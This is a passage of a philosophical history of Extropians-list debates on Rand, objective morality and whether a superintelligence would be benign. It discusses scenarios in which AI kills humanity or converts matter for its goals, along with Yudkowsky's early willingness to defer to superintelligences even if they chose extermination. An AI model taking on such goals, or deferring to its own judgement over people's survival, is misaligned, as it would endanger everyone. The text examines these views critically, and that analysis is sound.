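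By 2003 More had moved nearer to some of Rand's interpreters. In version 3.11 of *Principles of Extropy*, reprinted in the online magazine The Rational Argumentator, he explained that extropy was a metaphor for whatever contributes to our flourishing. Den Uyl and Rasmussen could have accepted that as a goal. Like them, More had to say which lives flourish without assuming the answer, but this was harder for him because he couldn't appeal to a fixed human nature.

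### What extropians owed to other people

More kept much of Rand's advice about how to treat others. Version 3.0 recommends trade over domination and respect for other people's control of their own lives. More described benevolence as a disposition to be helpful and denied that it was "an obligation to sacrifice our interests". Rand could have accepted most of this, but More gave different reasons for it.

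One of them was ordinary self-interest, since kindness makes other people more likely to be kind in return. In version 2.6 More wrote that game theory, the mathematical study of how people's choices depend on one another, had taught extropians the benefits of cooperation. He thought it also encouraged the long view appropriate to people who hope to live forever. Expecting a longer life strengthens one part of the case against predation, because a thief then has more future trade to lose. If Nora and Sam expect to share a workshop for three hundred years, she would lose far more by stealing his tools than if they expected to share it for a few. But she would still lose no trade by robbing the old man with the gold coins. A conviction would also be worse for her if she expected to live longer, and that may be enough to deter her, depending on how likely she thinks it is that anybody will find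 out.

More's other reason was that he thought benevolence goes naturally with self-confidence and an appreciation of what is valuable in others. In his 1993 essay, the superior being of the future is kind because of an "excess of health and self-confidence". This Nietzschean idea is attractive because people who feel secure often do find it easier to be generous, but it is a generalisation about people and has exceptions. Goertzel complained that extropians said oddly little about benevolence considering how much depended on it.

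Neither reason requires Rand's thesis that the interests of rational people never conflict. More asked for cooperation "wherever possible", which allows that it sometimes isn't possible. He also explained hostility differently from Rand, who held that people prey on others because they refuse to think. More wrote that evolution had left us with urges toward fear, conflict and domination, which we can rise above by understanding ourselves and respecting others. Thinking clearly helps in both accounts, but in More's a person can be hostile without having refused to think.

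The politics changed too. In version 2.6 More listed democracy with tribalism and feudalism among the systems that people were leaving behind, and he called the free market essential to progress. In version 3.0 he replaced the principle of Spontaneous Order with one called Open Society, a phrase also used by Popper, whose book of that name joined the reading list at the same time. Extropians now favoured the rule of law and didn't attach themselves to any economic structure "as ultimate ends". Bour (2022), in *On Max More's Extropianism*, describes this as a move from libertarianism to liberalism, which More made as his ideas reached a wider public. Rand held that capitalism followed from the nature of man, which left her little room to revise her politics in this way.

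### Derived values or chosen ones

In January 1998 a subscriber with the screen name Yak Wax remarked that extropy was about rational thought and asked what rational reason there was against culling people, or against murder in general. A follower of Rand would have said that murder is irrational because it is contrary to the murderer's own life. Musick (1998), in *Rationality and Ethics*, answered instead that rational thought is a tool that can evaluate decisions by reference to a person's goals, "but it cannot generate the goals themselves". On this view, someone who aimed to cause as many deaths as possible would be acting rationally by killing.

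Musick thought extropians had a reason not to murder because they wanted to increase extropy, and killing intelligent beings reduces it. The reason applied only to people with that goal. He thought it unlikely that one ethical system was rational for everybody, since everybody would then need the same goals. Rand had set out to refute this position, which is close to Hume's. Musick signed the message with the motto "Continual improvement is the highest good", which reads like a claim about what is good for everyone, but by his own argument he could only have meant that it was the highest good for him.

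In June, Daniel Fabulich (1998) raised a different problem, that extropians had no specific answer to questions of ethics. He could imagine an extreme answer, that the right action is whichever increases extropy the most. He thought many extropians would reject it because it would require them to steal, torture, kill or even commit suicide whenever this produced slightly more extropy than it destroyed. He was more attracted to a form of utilitarianism that would increase both people's total well-being and their number.

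Moss (1998) objected that Fabulich was judging one moral rule by another, and that someone could just as well use the extropian rule to argue that utilitarianism is wrong. Fabulich answered that he wasn't relying on utilitarianism. He was arguing that the extropian rule would require actions that most extropians already considered wrong.

This is a good reply, though it doesn't prove that torture is wrong. It shows that these extropians didn't treat extropy as their ultimate value. They had moral beliefs before they had the word, and they used those beliefs to test the idea. A pancritical rationalist can welcome this, since a rule that demands torture faces serious criticism. In Rand's theory, we are supposed to do the reverse and use the standard to decide which of our existing beliefs to keep. Her critics have used the extropians' method against her, and the honest thief who keeps the coins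 is a problem mainly for people who already think she shouldn't keep them.

The discussion soon turned to egoism, and subscribers raised the prudent predator problem without using that name. One argued that people respond in kind to how others treat them, so harming others is against one's own interest. Fabulich agreed that this is true much of the time, but said the world would still be much worse if everyone harmed others whenever they could get away with it. Moss answered that an egoist would ask only whether he would be better off as an egoist. Fabulich then argued from consistency that if it is rational for me to act only in my own interest, it is rational for you as well, and I will not like the result.

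Moss's argument seems stronger. An egoist can agree that egoism is rational for his neighbours and still hope they don't realise it. To rule out the predator, Fabulich needed to show that an egoist should care what would happen if everybody did the same, and consistency alone doesn't show that. Rand's argument from one's own rights to the rights of others has the same gap.

The messages show that extropians could reject the first step of Rand's ethics in public without anyone regarding them as less extropian. But a few messages aren't enough to establish what thousands of subscribers believed, and Ust and Rongey defended the axioms. When More asked the list that September for criticism of the draft of version 3.0, he said he wanted to express "our shared values and attitudes". He later thanked both Fabulich and Peter Voss, an AI developer whose views were much closer to Rand's, for commenting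 on the drafts.

### Attempts to put the two together

Some readers thought the separation was a mistake. Gennady Stolyarov II argued in *The Objectivist-Extropian Synthesis* (The Rational Argumentator, 2004) that each side had misunderstood the other. On his view, Objectivism and More's Principles are compatible, and each needs the other to achieve its goals fully. Each could fill a gap in the other, since Rand says little about technologies that would change human nature and More has no argument from the facts of life to a standard of value. But anyone combining the two has to decide whether Rand's axioms are open to criticism. If they are, her system loses the certainty she claimed for it, and if they aren't, the extropian has accepted a final authority.

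Orthodox Objectivists were wary for roughly this reason. In *Proactionary principles* (2010), an Objectivist blogger recommended More's "proactionary principle", under which governments should weigh what is lost by restricting a technology as well as the risk of allowing it. The blogger credited the principle with combining the virtues of rationality and productivity but was reluctant to praise More. The blogger thought More had misunderstood Objectivism and believed falsehoods that the Brandens had spread. A commenter added that More seemed to have no idea what axioms were. Both admitted they had never finished his essay on pancritical rationalism, and the blogger had stopped at the criticism of Objectivism.

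Zoltan Istvan's novel *The Transhumanist Wager* (2013) combines Rand's ideas with transhumanism in another way, and Murnane devotes a chapter to discussing it alongside Rand's heroes Howard Roark and John Galt. Its hero, Jethro Knights, gathers scientists in a floating city much as Galt gathers his strikers in a hidden valley. His philosophy tells a transhumanist first to protect his own existence and then to become as powerful as possible. It keeps Rand's concern with one's own life but drops her claim that a rational person has nothing to gain by force. Galt's strikers bring down their enemies mainly by refusing to work for them, whereas Knights goes to war with the world's governments and wins.

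## Objective morality and superintelligence on the Extropians list

In January 1998 a subscriber named Musick told the Extropians list that rational thought cannot generate a person's goals. By the end of that year Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted to build a seed AI, was arguing on the same list that rational thought might do so if the thinker was intelligent enough. He didn't claim to know what those goals would be. He proposed to build a superintelligence ("SI" on the list) and let it work out what was right. Other subscribers attacked almost every part of this plan over the following year, and Yudkowsky later gave it up.

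### A morality that nobody knows

Yudkowsky called his position Externalism and in January 1999 reduced it to three rules. First, morality exists independently of any observer, so "what should I do now" is the same kind of question as what mass a particle has. Second, nobody knows what this morality requires, and anything people say about it is a guess. Third, because human instincts can't influence it, it is probably as strange as quantum physics.

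The last rule is too hasty, since people can see the sun even though their eyes have no influence on it. A month earlier, Yudkowsky (1998) had himself made a similar comparison, suggesting that human goals correspond to something real in the way that the visual field usually corresponds to physical objects. If so, the instincts might be a fair guide to morality even though they have no effect on it.

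Yudkowsky distrusted goals such as survival and fun because evolution had produced them. He told Paul Hughes, a subscriber who put his own survival first, that Hughes was "just embracing a set of genetic puppet strings". He also considered fun an arbitrary set of evolutionary instructions. He wrote that he trusted evolution's design for his mind no more than its design for his body.

When somebody pointed out that people have fought wars over what is right, Yudkowsky answered that any argument against objective morality is also an argument against objective reality. People have fought wars over whether Jesus was the Son of God, and that question still has a correct answer. This refutes the argument from disagreement, but not every argument against objective morality, because people can settle many disputes about reality by looking, and Yudkowsky admitted that there was no comparable way to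 test a moral choice. "We have no perceptions", he wrote of morality, in a passage that Fabulich (1998) quoted in reply to him.

So why believe in it? James Ganong, another subscriber, asked how Yudkowsky could know that objective morality existed if nobody knew what it was. Yudkowsky said that he didn't know, and didn't necessarily believe in it, but that his best course was to act as if it existed. He had a kind of wager in mind. He didn't write it as an equation, but one makes it easier to check. Let p be the probability that some choices really are better than others, and V(A) the value of choice A if they are. If they aren't, he assumed, every choice is worth nothing. The expected value of A is then

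p × V(A) + (1 − p) × 0 = p × V(A)

Every option is multiplied by the same p, the probability that objective morality exists, so p never changes which option is best. Someone who thinks objective morality has a 1% chance of existing should therefore choose exactly as a believer would. Since nobody knows what V is, the sensible first step is to create a mind that can find out. Yudkowsky (1998) argued that even if life turned out to be bad, it would be "unqualifiedly good" for a superintelligence to discover this and act on it.

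The weak point in Yudkowsky's wager is that it assigns zero value to every outcome if objective morality doesn't exist. Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, objected that a goal can have value to one agent and to nobody else, which is a third possibility besides objective value and no value at all. Suppose Nora, the electrician, is deciding whether to support a project that would put a superintelligence in charge of the world. If objective morality exists, the project is worth 10. If it doesn't, the project would still destroy things she cares about, which she counts as a loss of 1. At p = 1%, Yudkowsky's sum gives 0.01 × 10, or 0.1, so she should support the project. Including her own loss subtracts 0.99 × 1, which brings the total to −0.89, so she should oppose it. The two kinds of value may not fit on one scale, but in that case the wager fails too, because it depends on putting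 the absence of objective value at zero on the scale that measures its presence.

Alejandro Dubrovsky also objected that if morality is real, the right way to behave might be to act as though it weren't. Yudkowsky agreed. He said that anyone who let the Singularity, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, override every other moral consideration would probably end up in prison, so one had to respect other people's wishes to get along. He seems to have treated the objection as a point about tactics, but it is more general, because people who don't know what objective morality requires can't know that it favours finding out.

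### Whether "objective morality" means anything

Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, couldn't see what would single out one moral system as the absolute one. Finney (1998) asked the list to think of a moral system as an algorithm that takes a situation and ranks the possible actions from best to worst. He reasoned that since there are infinitely many computer programs, there are probably infinitely many moral systems, including ones that most people would call immoral.

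Yudkowsky replied that he defined a moral system in almost exactly this way, and that he didn't know the answer. He thought the same puzzle arose about reality, where one could ask what makes one description of the world true out of all those a creature might adopt. He could find no good reason why objective morality or objective reality should exist, and hoped there was an explanation on a level "from which you and I look like goldfish".

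Finney returned to the question in January. Finney (1999) wrote that the only definitions he knew were circular, because objective morality was a system for telling which actions are moral, and "moral" meant in keeping with objective morality. Yudkowsky proposed defining it instead as "the set of choices made by an SI". In his proposal, superintelligences would either all make the same choice or at least agree that some choices were wrong.

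That isn't circular, but it proves less than he needed. If "right" just means whatever superintelligences choose, then they will do right by definition, which is no reassurance about how they will act. A superintelligence that tortured people for fun would be right, provided that the others agreed. The day before, Yudkowsky had described objective morality differently, as an unknown physical object that roughly corresponds to human goals and "motivates superintelligences". On that description, superintelligences discover what is right rather than create it, so their choices are only evidence of it. But Finney's question remains, since somebody still has to say what they would be discovering. Yudkowsky's posts give both answers to the question of whether superintelligences create or discover what is right. Plato has Socrates ask much the same question about piety and the gods.

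Scott Badger thought the search for objective morality was pointless. Yudkowsky had said he didn't know that objective morality didn't exist. Badger replied that he didn't know that God didn't live in a ranch-style house on his side of town, but he wasn't going to start knocking on doors. He told the list that he had given up objective moral values along with religion, and he recommended doing so.

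Lee Daniel Crocker argued for searching for an objective morality anyway. People trust that any two sufficiently intelligent beings would reach the same conclusions about nature, Crocker wrote, and they call this objective reality. Their methods for studying nature took a long time to become that good. He thought methods for studying morality might also improve, until he could bet his life that another intelligent being would reach the same moral conclusion as he did. He wasn't confident this would happen, but he saw no barrier to it.

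Badger asked whether a superintelligence from Earth would have exactly the same moral system as one from Vega. He expected highly evolved species to have similar morals because natural selection and social life would have shaped them all, but that would explain their agreement without any objective morality. If ten thousand species agreed and the next one didn't, their agreement alone wouldn't show that it was mistaken. Astronomers can check their claims with instruments that don't depend on anybody's opinion, whereas Crocker's version of objective morality relies only on the opinions of intelligent beings. Badger's point is especially awkward for the plan to build a seed AI, which would not have been shaped by natural selection or social life and so would lack even these ordinary reasons to resemble us.

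Billy Brown was Yudkowsky's most careful ally. He listed three ways the search for an objective morality might end. People might find proof that some moral system is correct, in which case they would be stuck with it. They might find proof that none is correct, and could then do as they liked. Or they might be unable to tell, which was where most of them gave up. Brown thought they should instead improve their ability to figure things out and return to the problem later.

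Finney and a subscriber called Mark had argued that people can work out a good moral code only after making some basic, subjective decisions about which outcomes are good. Brown (1999) agreed completely that this was true of humans at present, but he wondered whether it was a feature of reality or only of human brains. The only way he saw to find out was to create beings without our limitations "and see what they come up with". In the meantime he would go by his own best guess. He also admitted that he probably couldn't tell a real proof from a flawed one. This is a problem for his proposal, because if a machine gave him a proof that morality required something dreadful, he would have no way to check whether the proof was sound.

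### Whether a superintelligence would be moral

The most thorough reply to Yudkowsky in December 1998 came from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the London School of Economics who later wrote *Superintelligence*. Bostrom denied that people are completely ignorant about morality. He wrote that probably everyone on the list knew it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun, and that they could list many similar truths. He asked whether they had all fallen for a huge illusion.

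This affects what to build and when. Bostrom felt pretty sure that it would be right to wait a year if it is good that people now alive survive the Singularity and waiting would greatly improve their chances. He granted that evolution might have made human morality arbitrary, but he didn't think this mattered, because the laws of physics may also be arbitrary and are still real. He found it unsurprising that the meanings of "moral" and "good" have something to do with human concerns, since they are words in a human language.

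Yudkowsky didn't accept even the torture example as certain. He thought it at least 90% likely that such torture isn't right, and said he would cheerfully shoot the torturer. But he could imagine that intensity of experience is the ultimate good, or that the torturer's joy counts and the victim's pain doesn't. He answered Bostrom's claim that human morality is arbitrary but real by replacing "morality" with "reality". Someone five hundred years ago, he argued, could have said that the flatness of the Earth was a human opinion, and that "true" was only a word in a human language.

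His argument here is weaker than he thought. People who believed in a flat Earth were wrong because the Earth has a shape, and sailors and astronomers could find out what it was. Saying that everyone may be equally wrong about torture requires assuming that there is a moral fact independent of opinion, which was the point in dispute.

He thought nobody needed to decide whether to wait. If it really was moral for people to survive, the superintelligences would be bound by the same reasoning and would ensure it. If the reasoning was mistaken, they would be right to ignore it. "If the PSEs aren't bound by morality, we have a REAL problem", he added, referring to post-Singularity entities, but he saw no way to find out except by trying. He was in a hurry because he expected humanity to destroy itself. In a March 1999 message that den Otter quoted, he put its chance of survival at 30% at most,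 and expected a nanotechnology war before 2015 and the first seed AI around 2020.

Bostrom responded to the sentence about the real problem. He was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral", as Yudkowsky (1998) quoted him two days later. He wrote that some very intelligent people are very wicked, and he saw no reason why it should become impossible to be morally bad above a certain level of intelligence. Yudkowsky's plan depends on there being such a reason. Even if moral truths exist and the machine knows them all, it must also care about them for the plan to work. A historian, for example, can know exactly what a medieval monk believed he ought to do without feeling any urge to do it.

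Fabulich asked why a superintelligence would care about others. He argued that it would judge any new goal by the goals it already had, so it might never reach the correct ones, however intelligent it was. He also asked why it wouldn't just follow its own self-interest, a term he used broadly enough to cover Mother Teresa's care for the dying. A machine could become extremely good at pursuing its interests in this sense without ever coming to share anyone else's.

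Yudkowsky's answer was to start the machine with no interests at all. A programmer who wants a utilitarian machine has to give it an unjustified goal, happiness. Under Externalism, he wrote, "all goals" could start at zero value, and the machine would accept only those it could justify from a blank slate. A subscriber called Samael pointed out that a program has to be designed to do something, and will have no goal unless someone gives it one. Brown (1998) explained that under Yudkowsky's design the machine was supposed to create its own goals from its understanding of the world. But a machine that values nothing has no reason to look for goals. Yudkowsky's design had an "interim" goal system for the period before the machine found the real answer, and whoever wrote that system would already have decided what the machine should try to do.

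Even if the plan had succeeded, people might not have liked the result. Paul Hughes quoted Yudkowsky as willing to accept that exterminating humanity "may be the ethically correct thing to do". Yudkowsky would leave such decisions to superintelligences rather than act on them himself, even if he knew they would decide that we should die. In January he told the list that if it came down to "Us or Them", he was with Them, and that he expected no preferential treatment in return.

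Hughes replied with the example of the Borg, a collective of part-machine beings in *Star Trek* who absorb everyone they meet in the pursuit of perfection. The Borg are far ahead of us technologically, and Hughes asked whether Yudkowsky would join them if they arrived today. He wrote that an atomic bomb is more powerful than a firecracker, but that this doesn't make it good.

In these posts Yudkowsky expected a rational machine to be *right*, but he didn't promise that it would be benign. His view was hopeful only for someone who cared more about the right thing happening, whatever it was, than about staying alive. People who read only the first half of his argument could easily have missed that condition.

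### Two meanings of "Objectivist"

In the middle of the January debate, Yudkowsky summed it up with a joke. The "Subjectivist" says that if there were an objective morality, he would have found it by now. The "Objectivist" says that he himself doesn't even understand the problem, and recommends trying again after an IQ upgrade. Samael (1999) asked what the Objectivist didn't understand, saying he might agree with him. The capitalised "Objectivist" here means someone who believes in objective morality. Nobody in the exchange was talking about Ayn Rand, but a reader of the archive could easily mistake the whole argument for one about her followers.

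Ten months later, Daniel Ust used "objective" in Rand's sense on the same list, following her division of moral theories into intrinsic, subjective and objective. His example of an intrinsic theory was the Ten Commandments, which people take to be good in themselves and not because of their effects. Ust conceded that what most people call objective is what Rand called intrinsic, and that the common usage might be better.

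By this classification, Yudkowsky's Externalism was an intrinsic theory, because it made morality independent of every observer. Rand would have rejected it for that reason, and she would probably have seen a stolen concept in the idea that morality exists as a particle does and can be discovered by a mind with no needs. Yudkowsky's blank machine also resembles her indestructible robot, since neither begins with anything to gain or lose.

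Rand and Yudkowsky both expected reason to arrive at one correct answer about morality, thought most people's moral feelings were a poor guide to it, and refused to leave the ultimate goal to taste. But Rand claimed to have derived the answer from the facts of life, in a form anyone could follow, while Yudkowsky did not specify one. His second rule, that nobody knows what the objective morality is, excludes her theory along with all the others, and he aimed his remark about puppet strings at anyone who treats survival as the obvious first goal. A follower of Rand could answer that she appealed to a choice, not an instinct. But Yudkowsky wanted a justification for every assumption, and Rand offered none for that choice.

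Yudkowsky knew Ayn Rand's followers and disliked their ethics. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, a statement of what supporters of the Singularity believe, Yudkowsky (2000) used "Objectivists" for people who regard altruism as evil. He noted that several transhumanist philosophies were selfish in their foundations, but in such a formal sense that taking pleasure in charity would count as selfish. Only "loony Objectivists", he said, would mind the charity. He thought these philosophies were part of an overreaction to Communism. Within about a year, he had used the word in both senses, for people like himself and for people he considered cranks.

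### Members who reasoned from life to machines

Nobody in these threads argued from Rand's premises to a conclusion about how an AI would behave, though people debated objective morality and superintelligence at length and some of them had certainly read her. If her ethics had led extropians to expect benign machines, one would hope to see it here. The list had many members, though, and someone may have made the argument in another thread.

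Ust had the best opportunity to apply Rand's argument to machines, but he didn't mention them. Damien Broderick had compared the search for an external morality to asking about "the ice-cream preferences of a dust cloud". He thought that morality was a program for guiding complex social beings, and that evolution had set its goals arbitrarily. Ust replied that Robinson Crusoe needs morality before Friday arrives, since he still has to decide how to live, and asked the list why anything would need values, which is Rand's opening question. He also said that morality "need not be the same for each species or type of being", because different beings have different needs. Anyone who extended this to an AI would have to expect the AI's morality to suit its own needs.

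Den Otter came closer to an argument about machines, but he didn't expect a superhuman mind to be benign. He held that seeking to live and prosper is "*always* a good decision", whether or not morality is objective, if only because it gives one time to think about such questions. This sounds like Rand, but he didn't cite her, and his reason is closer to Nozick's point that life is useful for whatever else one wants. He concluded that any superhuman mind other than oneself is an unacceptable threat, because it would be unpredictable and everyone else would be at its mercy. In his view, a rational person would therefore delay the Singularity until he could become such a mind himself, and should move to Mars in the meantime. He thought libertarians and individualists would have to agree.

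Max More answered him with something like the trader principle. In a message from the summer of 1999 that Yudkowsky quoted, More wrote that even "superpowerful and ultraintelligent beings should benefit from cooperation and exchange". Den Otter found this hard to imagine, because a mind that could expand itself at will could make more computing modules when it ran into an obstacle, and could remove its desire for company or create its own companions. Yudkowsky agreed with den Otter here.

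Den Otter's reply seems right, at least for a mind far ahead of everyone else. Even a very capable person gains by trading, because an hour spent on one job is an hour lost to another. But someone who can copy himself may gain more by taking the materials his trading partners now use and running his copies on them. More didn't rely on cooperation alone. He said that some superintelligences might want to wipe people out and that it made sense to deal with them from a position of strength. He preferred enhancing human intelligence to building independent machines, because he wanted to become something better rather than be replaced by it.

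### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In March 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that with enough superintelligence he and Crocker would arrive at the same truth "no matter what ideas we started out with". But in the next paragraph he allowed that very advanced minds might be sensitive to their initial conditions, in which case they wouldn't all arrive there. He worried more about some newly enhanced human running amok.

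In November the list was discussing whether to build objective morality into an AI. John Clark had warned that if objective morality existed but its existence couldn't be proved, a machine told to settle the question first would search forever. E. Shaun Russell compared such programming to parents teaching children that killing is bad, when there are exceptions such as self-defence. Yudkowsky replied that this was the root of his own worry. He thought his reasoning was sound, but as a human he could also use common sense. A machine that implemented the reasoning directly would be "too crystalline". It might do "dumb things like converting the entire Universe into a set of regular polyhedra", and fail to notice mistakes its designers hadn't known about.

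He still called this dumb. He feared that the machine would fall short of intelligence, a problem that a flexible enough design would solve. He hadn't yet accepted that a machine might understand everything, make no mistakes and still want polyhedra, the possibility the orthogonality thesis describes.

*The Singularitarian Principles*, which he revised in April 2001, shows how far his views had changed. He wrote that he had once been sure "that superintelligent meant super-ethical", and that this would take the form of kindness and love. He now marked the first belief as probably true and the second as unknown. He also described futures in which superintelligences have no particular reason to be fond of people and break them up for spare atoms. He was still prepared to defer to the superintelligences, adding that perhaps they would then be right and people intelligent enough to understand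 the issue would agree.

Two months later, in the book-length paper *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) treated the machine's benevolence as something for its designers to achieve. He asked whether an AI would be "benevolent or malevolent, safe or uncaring", and set out design features meant to make it benevolent. One section title, "Selfishness is an Evolved Trait", goes against den Otter and, less directly, against anyone who takes a rational mind to be an egoist by nature. Yudkowsky also discussed a machine that has to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, and kills everyone by turning the solar system into computers to do it. He pointed out that the story frightens people because they all know that this is unfriendly. People use complicated mental machinery to make such judgements, and he hoped that an AI that fully understood that machinery could make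 them too.

In 1998 he had wanted to keep human prejudices out of the machine, but he now thought it needed much of what he had called prejudices to be safe. He kept some of the older hope, imagining a perfect Friendly AI that would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers had got "friendly" wrong. But he treated this as an ideal to aim for and didn't expect it to happen by itself.

Yudkowsky described his error in a series of essays in 2008, later collected on the forum LessWrong. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he explained how he had come to see an AI as a process that steers the world toward some outcomes and away from others, with nothing inside it that would notice if the outcomes were worthless. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he wrote that his early plans, had they worked, could have destroyed the world. By then he agreed with much of what Bostrom had told him ten years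 before: that human moral judgements are worth something, and that intelligence doesn't guarantee them.

Yudkowsky's main essay on Rand's circle, *Guardians of Ayn Rand* (December 2007), has little to do with machines. In it he asked how a group that praised reason and independence had ended up behaving like a cult. He thought Rand had treated her system as finished and left no room to improve it, whereas physicists admire Newton and go beyond him. He also complained that she wrote about rationality without learning probability theory or the psychology of error. Max More had criticised the orthodox Objectivists on similar grounds. Neither man was objecting to the derivation of values from life, and nothing in the essay suggests that Yudkowsky had ever drawn his hopes for AI from Rand.

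In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the institute Yudkowsky founded, take almost the opposite position from the one Yudkowsky defended on the list. They argue that developers grow modern AI systems by training and don't choose their goals in any detail, so a superintelligence built this way would have strange goals and would kill everyone in pursuing them. They call for governments to stop anyone from building one. In 1998 Yudkowsky thought the only way to find out whether superintelligences would be moral was to build one. In 2025 he still thought that a single attempt would settle the question, but he now opposed making the attempt for that reason.

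Marc Geddes still defended objective morality after Yudkowsky gave it up. He posted to SL4, a mailing list about the far future that Yudkowsky had started, and announced that he was leaving with "guns blazing". In *Geddes's final hurrah*, Geddes (2005) offered four proofs that objective morality exists and a fifth that combined them. He first argued that people couldn't reason about their wishes without the process of thought, so thought must matter more than wishes, and its laws are the same for every mind. This has the same form as the argument that life is the ultimate value because all other values depend on it, and the same flaw. His second proof was that a mind needs fixed rules to connect its predictions with its choices. He counted such rules as an objective morality, but a burglar's mind also has them, so having them doesn't make a mind moral. In his fourth proof, he concluded from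 a physics theorem about the freedom of experimenters and particles that particles are moral agents.

His third proof, the most interesting, starts from the fact that no mind has time to try every possible line of thought, so it has to use rules of thumb to decide which to pursue. Geddes regarded these decisions as value judgements, because mathematicians call a proof elegant or an argument beautiful. He argued that harder problems have more possible lines of thought, so such judgements matter more as intelligence increases, and that past some threshold "intelligence implies morality". He was right that minds need these rules of thumb. A good chess player, for example, ignores most of the legal moves. But judging that a line of thought looks promising is a judgement about how to get an answer. A poisoner can make many such judgements in choosing a poison without gaining any reason to spare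 the victim.

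## Peter Voss, John C. Wright and machines that reason their way to ethics

Like Geddes, Peter Voss believed that intelligence brings morality with it, but Voss also acknowledged learning a good deal from Rand. He commented on More's drafts of the extropian principles in 1998, and Podbean's *About Peter Voss* describes extropianism as the philosophy that "best embodies" his quest. He has spent about twenty years trying to build the kind of machine he described. The evidence linking Rand to the hope for benign machines seems stronger for him than for any other extropian.

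### What Voss took from Rand

Voss started out as an electronics engineer. In The Troubadour Podcast's *Exploring the Future of Artificial General Intelligence with Peter Voss*, an undated interview whose topical references suggest 2024, he recalled that his business software company had started in a garage and grown to 400 people. According to Singularity Weblog's *Peter Voss [Part 2]*, he sold his stake in the company in 1993 and turned to philosophy, psychology and the study of intelligence. He discovered Rand at about the same time. By his account, he and two colleagues later coined the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI.

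In 2005 the Atlasphere, a website for Rand's admirers, asked Peter Voss how her philosophy had influenced his work. Voss said that reading Rand had felt like "coming home". He said she had helped him clarify his values and his business ethics, and that her theory of knowledge had inspired important parts of his theory of intelligence. A commenter signing as jimf later quoted the exchange under Dale's *The Superlative Summary* (2007), a blog post critical of transhumanists.

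Voss singled out what Rand wrote about concepts and context. He wanted machines that could form concepts for themselves, as people do, and The Atlas Society's *Peter Voss* credits him with co-writing a white paper called "Concepts Is All You Need". In *Implications of Adaptive Artificial General Intelligence, for Legal Rights and Obligations*, Voss (2006) contrasted machines that learn from experience, as children do, with conventional programs. He illustrated the role of context with the rule that you should never hurt another person. People understand without being told that the rule assumes nobody is attacking them, but a programmer would have to write that exception into a conventional program.

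Voss told the Atlasphere that Rand's view of free will ruled out human-level AI, the goal of his project. She held that no earlier cause determines a person's choice to think, whereas everything a computer does has a cause. Voss said he had spent several months writing up a way to resolve the conflict. The result is probably "The Nature of Freewill", an essay of his that the Lifeboat Foundation lists.

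This disagreement matters for ethics too. In Rand's theory, people go wrong by choosing not to think. If a machine's thinking has causes, its builders might make one that never evades a fact, which would support Voss's hopes. But Rand's morality binds only those who choose to live. Voss could say that a choice can have causes, but he would then need a reason to expect a machine to choose life, and he didn't expect that it would.

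### A moral adviser

The 2006 article began as a lecture in December 2005 at a colloquium in Florida on the law of "transhuman persons". Voss warned that his statements were controversial and that he had no room to support them. He expected AGI to arrive in three to six years, too soon for the legal system to respond, so much depended on what the machines would be like.

Voss thought AGIs would make people more rational and more moral. He expected everyone to have a personal AGI to talk things over with, which could ask someone about to lose his temper whether this was really a smart thing to do. He believed that people often behave better once they have thought through the effects of what they plan to do. He also expected AGI to reduce poverty, and thought that societies tend to become more benevolent as they grow richer.

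Suppose Nora has such an adviser when she finds the gold coins under the old man's floor. If she asks it how keeping them would affect her, it may tell her she would be better off. More foresight prevents the theft only if the theft is shortsighted. Voss seems to have assumed that wrongdoing generally is shortsighted, because he believed that "ultimately, we all desire the long-term outcome of people being happy". If everyone has that goal, a bad act is a mistake about how to reach it, which a good adviser can point out. But Nora may want the gold more than she wants people to be happy.

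Voss noticed part of this problem. He asked whether AGIs would be "moral amplifiers" that make bad people worse and good people better. He didn't answer, though he plainly expected their influence to be good overall.

Voss expected the machines themselves to behave well for two main reasons. They would understand the consequences of their actions better than people do, and they would lack the evolved survival instincts that often interfere with moral conduct in humans. He added that virtues such as honesty and integrity are by-products of rationality, drawing on earlier work in which he asked whether one could devise a moral system from rationality alone. Rationality seems to require honesty with oneself, since false beliefs spoil plans, but a person can deceive others without deceiving herself.

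Voss also differs from Rand in blaming the instincts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand (1905—1982)* explains that, in her view, people are born morally blank, and a chronic desire to steal or kill comes from mistaken development and bad habits, just as laziness does. If she was right, lacking instincts gives a machine no moral advantage over a human baby. Voss is closer here to Max More, who traced hostility to urges left over from evolution.

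Voss also argued that people should fear an AGI without a mind of its own more than one that has one, because a tool is only as moral as its owner, while an independent mind "may well be benign, rational, and moral". He didn't think this was guaranteed. He wrote that it would matter whether the military or his own company built the first AGI, since the military might design it to kill enemies and his company might design it to help people with their daily lives.

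Yet in the same article Voss wrote that AGIs were unlikely to have their own agendas, which is hard to reconcile with the argument about tools. If a thief tells his AGI to plan a burglary, it can refuse only if it has a goal that takes priority over his instructions. An AGI with no agenda except its owner's is the tool Voss feared. He still hadn't resolved this when he proposed a "personal personal personal assistant" on The Troubadour Podcast. Each user would own the assistant, and it would serve the user's agenda rather than a corporation's. This would protect users from corporations but would not stop a thief from using his assistant against his neighbours.

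### Objectivist principles without Rand

The podcast's host runs a reading club for classic literature and counts Rand among the canonical writers. He liked the idea of AGI as a tool but doubted most of the rest. Voss told him that an AGI would come up with "very much objectivist principles", and would do so without Ayn Rand. Voss meant a machine that forms concepts, keeps learning and can direct its own reasoning, not ChatGPT, which he thought couldn't reflect on its own thinking.

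The host asked how a machine could write something like the Declaration of Independence without a love of freedom. Voss's argument comes out over several replies:

1. The purpose of ethics is human flourishing.
2. People can treat ethics as a science, so that once its purpose is settled, certain conclusions follow.
3. One of them is that people need individual freedom in order to flourish.
4. An AGI would reason about such questions better than people do, and without their reluctance to accept new conclusions.
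5. So it would arrive at something close to Objectivist principles, and sooner than people did.
6. It would have no wish to flourish itself, and no hatred or jealousy to distort its judgement.

The host challenged the first step, arguing that many philosophies don't start from human flourishing. He said people took thousands of years to conclude that everyone should be treated equally, so somebody had to discover that idea. Voss answered that the importance of human flourishing is "the given". He later said that what people want would guide an AGI's ultimate goals, such as curing cancer, and that the AGI would then work largely on its own.

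People give the machine a goal, and it works out how to achieve it, much as in Musick's account of rational thought. Voss concludes that people should be left free if the goal is for them to flourish, which is conditional in the same way as the advice about the spoiled milk.

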